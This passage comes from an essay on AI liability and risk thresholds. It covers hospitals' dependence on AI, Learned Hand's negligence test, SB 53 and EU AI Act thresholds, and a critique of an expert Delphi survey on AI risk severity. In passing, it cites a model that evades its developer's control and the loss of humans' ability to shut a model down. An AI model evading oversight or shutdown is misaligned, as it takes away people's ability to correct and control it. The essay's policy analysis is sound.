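Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on how much harm was at stake. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose regular drills cost the third hospital $200,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a $12 million shutdown from 6% to 1%. The drills save $600,000 a year on average, so by Hand's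 test the hospital should have held them. Courts also consider other things, such as what similar hospitals do.

Under strict liability, a supplier may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI, and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient at the second hospital could sue the supplier under such a law without proving carelessness. A patient at the third hospital probably couldn't, because the software had no defect. That patient would have to show that the hospital was negligent, which is harder if every other hospital has also let its procedures lapse.

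Newer AI laws also set thresholds for the scale of harm. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed origins, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. If every hospital in California closed because staff no longer had manual procedures to fall back on, and hundreds of patients died, the closure would not meet this definition.

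### Harm that never crosses a threshold

A threshold for single incidents can miss a large harm made up of many small losses. Suppose dependence on AI costs each of 5,000 hospitals $400,000 a year in delays and repeated work. The total is $2 billion a year, well above Apollo Research's $1.4 billion threshold, but each hospital's loss is only 1/3,500 of that threshold. Regulators won't see anything unusual unless someone adds up the losses.

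Dependence can also grow for years without causing any loss, as fallbacks disappear while the system runs well. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their grading because it was too uncertain for their method. Leaving it out makes sense for a method that needs a price for each scenario, but policymakers should not take it as evidence that disempowerment is a small risk.

Stix and colleagues' concept of a "state of vulnerability" comes closer to covering dependence. Society enters this state when an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability that one malfunction or misaligned goal could cause a serious loss of control. The state can exist before anyone is hurt, and they recommend avoiding or delaying it. To cover dependence, the concept would also have to include whether people could carry on after they switched the system off.

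European rules are less tied to single incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. They can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its reach, which they presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Reach is a better indicator of dependence than training effort, but it doesn't show how many of those users have a fallback.

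The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A literal reading might include a hospital that can't safely switch off its model. The definition sets no minimum loss and, as Stix and colleagues point out, does not require the loss of control to be irreversible. It could also cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction, so regulators would still need some measure of scale to decide which cases deserve their time.

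The great advantage of incident thresholds is that a regulator can count deaths more easily than it can judge whether a country has become too dependent on AI. But some signs of dependence are measurable. To catch dependence before it harms patients, a health ministry could require every hospital to run a one-day AI shutdown drill and step in if more than a tenth of them had to turn patients away.

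### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) compared 24 kinds of AI risk by scale, based on the judgments of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

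Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance and unsafe use, and 127 in loss of human agency and autonomy. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels covered ten types of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
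|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

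The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. In a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and every risk kept at least a 5% chance. Overreliance and loss of human agency were not among the five, so the average estimate for each lay between 5% and 10%.

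Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them. Loss of human agency was outside the top five on both lists. One expert, citing gradual disempowerment, estimated that it had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe without additional measures and a 5% chance with them.

The study offers two possible explanations for overreliance's different ranks. People may worry more about familiar risks outside their own field, or they may care about harms that the severity scale leaves out. The second explanation is plausible, because the ten types of harm don't include losing a skill or the ability to manage without AI. If staff in all of a country's hospitals forgot their manual procedures, the harm could still score "negligible" until something went wrong.

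### How far to trust the estimates

A 5% chance of catastrophe is less dramatic than it sounds, because a loss of $100 billion over five years counts as a catastrophe. That is $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of the world's economic output. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, told experts to grade a risk by the highest level that any type of harm reached. An expert who expected overreliance to waste $100 billion would therefore give it the same grade as one who expected it to kill a million people. Treating these outcomes as equal puts the value of a life at $100,000, whereas American regulators typically use more than $10 million.

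The experts also seem to have counted harm differently. In their written comments, one pointed out that a single court case involving an AI-invented legal citation could easily cost $10,000. Another added up a year of worldwide losses from AI-assisted scams. Someone who counts single cases will grade a widespread harm much lower than someone who counts the total.

Ranking risks by severity can also hide large differences in harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that a risk's expected severity is the average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, while another has an equal chance of causing level 1 or level 5. Both have an expected severity of 3. But if the harm is deaths, the first would kill at most 99 people and the second would kill more than 500,000 on average. The average counts each level as one point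 higher than the last, although moving up a level can multiply the harm by a hundred or more.

Even with a perfect scale, the experts might predict poorly. The researchers acknowledge that they surveyed specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that in earlier research such specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be unusually worried about them, and only 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed this one.

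These biases probably raise the estimates, but others could lower the estimates for dependence in particular. According to the study, experts may find it easier to picture a cyberattack reaching level 5 than a slow loss of skill doing so. The five-year horizon also leaves little time for such a loss to show. The estimates are reasonable evidence that specialists take overreliance seriously and expect other risks to do more damage by 2030, but much weaker evidence of where dependence would rank over fifty years.

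The survey is more useful on who should act. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts thought users and the wider public were most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Adding up the harm can therefore show who needs protection without showing who can provide it. One expert argued that organisations that deploy AI would be responsible for overreliance if they ignored available ways of reducing it. Others disagreed about loss of agency, with one placing the main responsibility on users and another on developers, so knowing the type of risk was not enough to settle who was responsible. It is much easier to see who let the fallback lapse when looking at a particular harm, such as the third hospital's shutdown.

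### Origin for the remedy, scale for the urgency

The origin of a harm matters more than its scale when people are working out what went wrong and how to prevent it. A dependence harm may still deserve less attention than a large cyberattack. If the third hospital had closed for one hour instead of three days, it would still need to restore its manual procedures, but a health ministry would be right to help other hospitals first.

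Urgency also depends on how long a remedy will stay available. One expert in the Delphi study expected loss of human agency to be neglected over the next five years, even though those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes. If so, a severity scale that stops at 2030 would rank the risk low during the period when action would help most.

The same can be true of a single hospital. Suppose only three nurses at a hospital can still assign beds by hand, and all of them will retire within two years. Having them train their colleagues now would cost $100,000. After they retire, the hospital would have to pay outsiders $1 million to rebuild the procedures. The hospital has not yet lost money or harmed a patient, but its managers should start the training this year.
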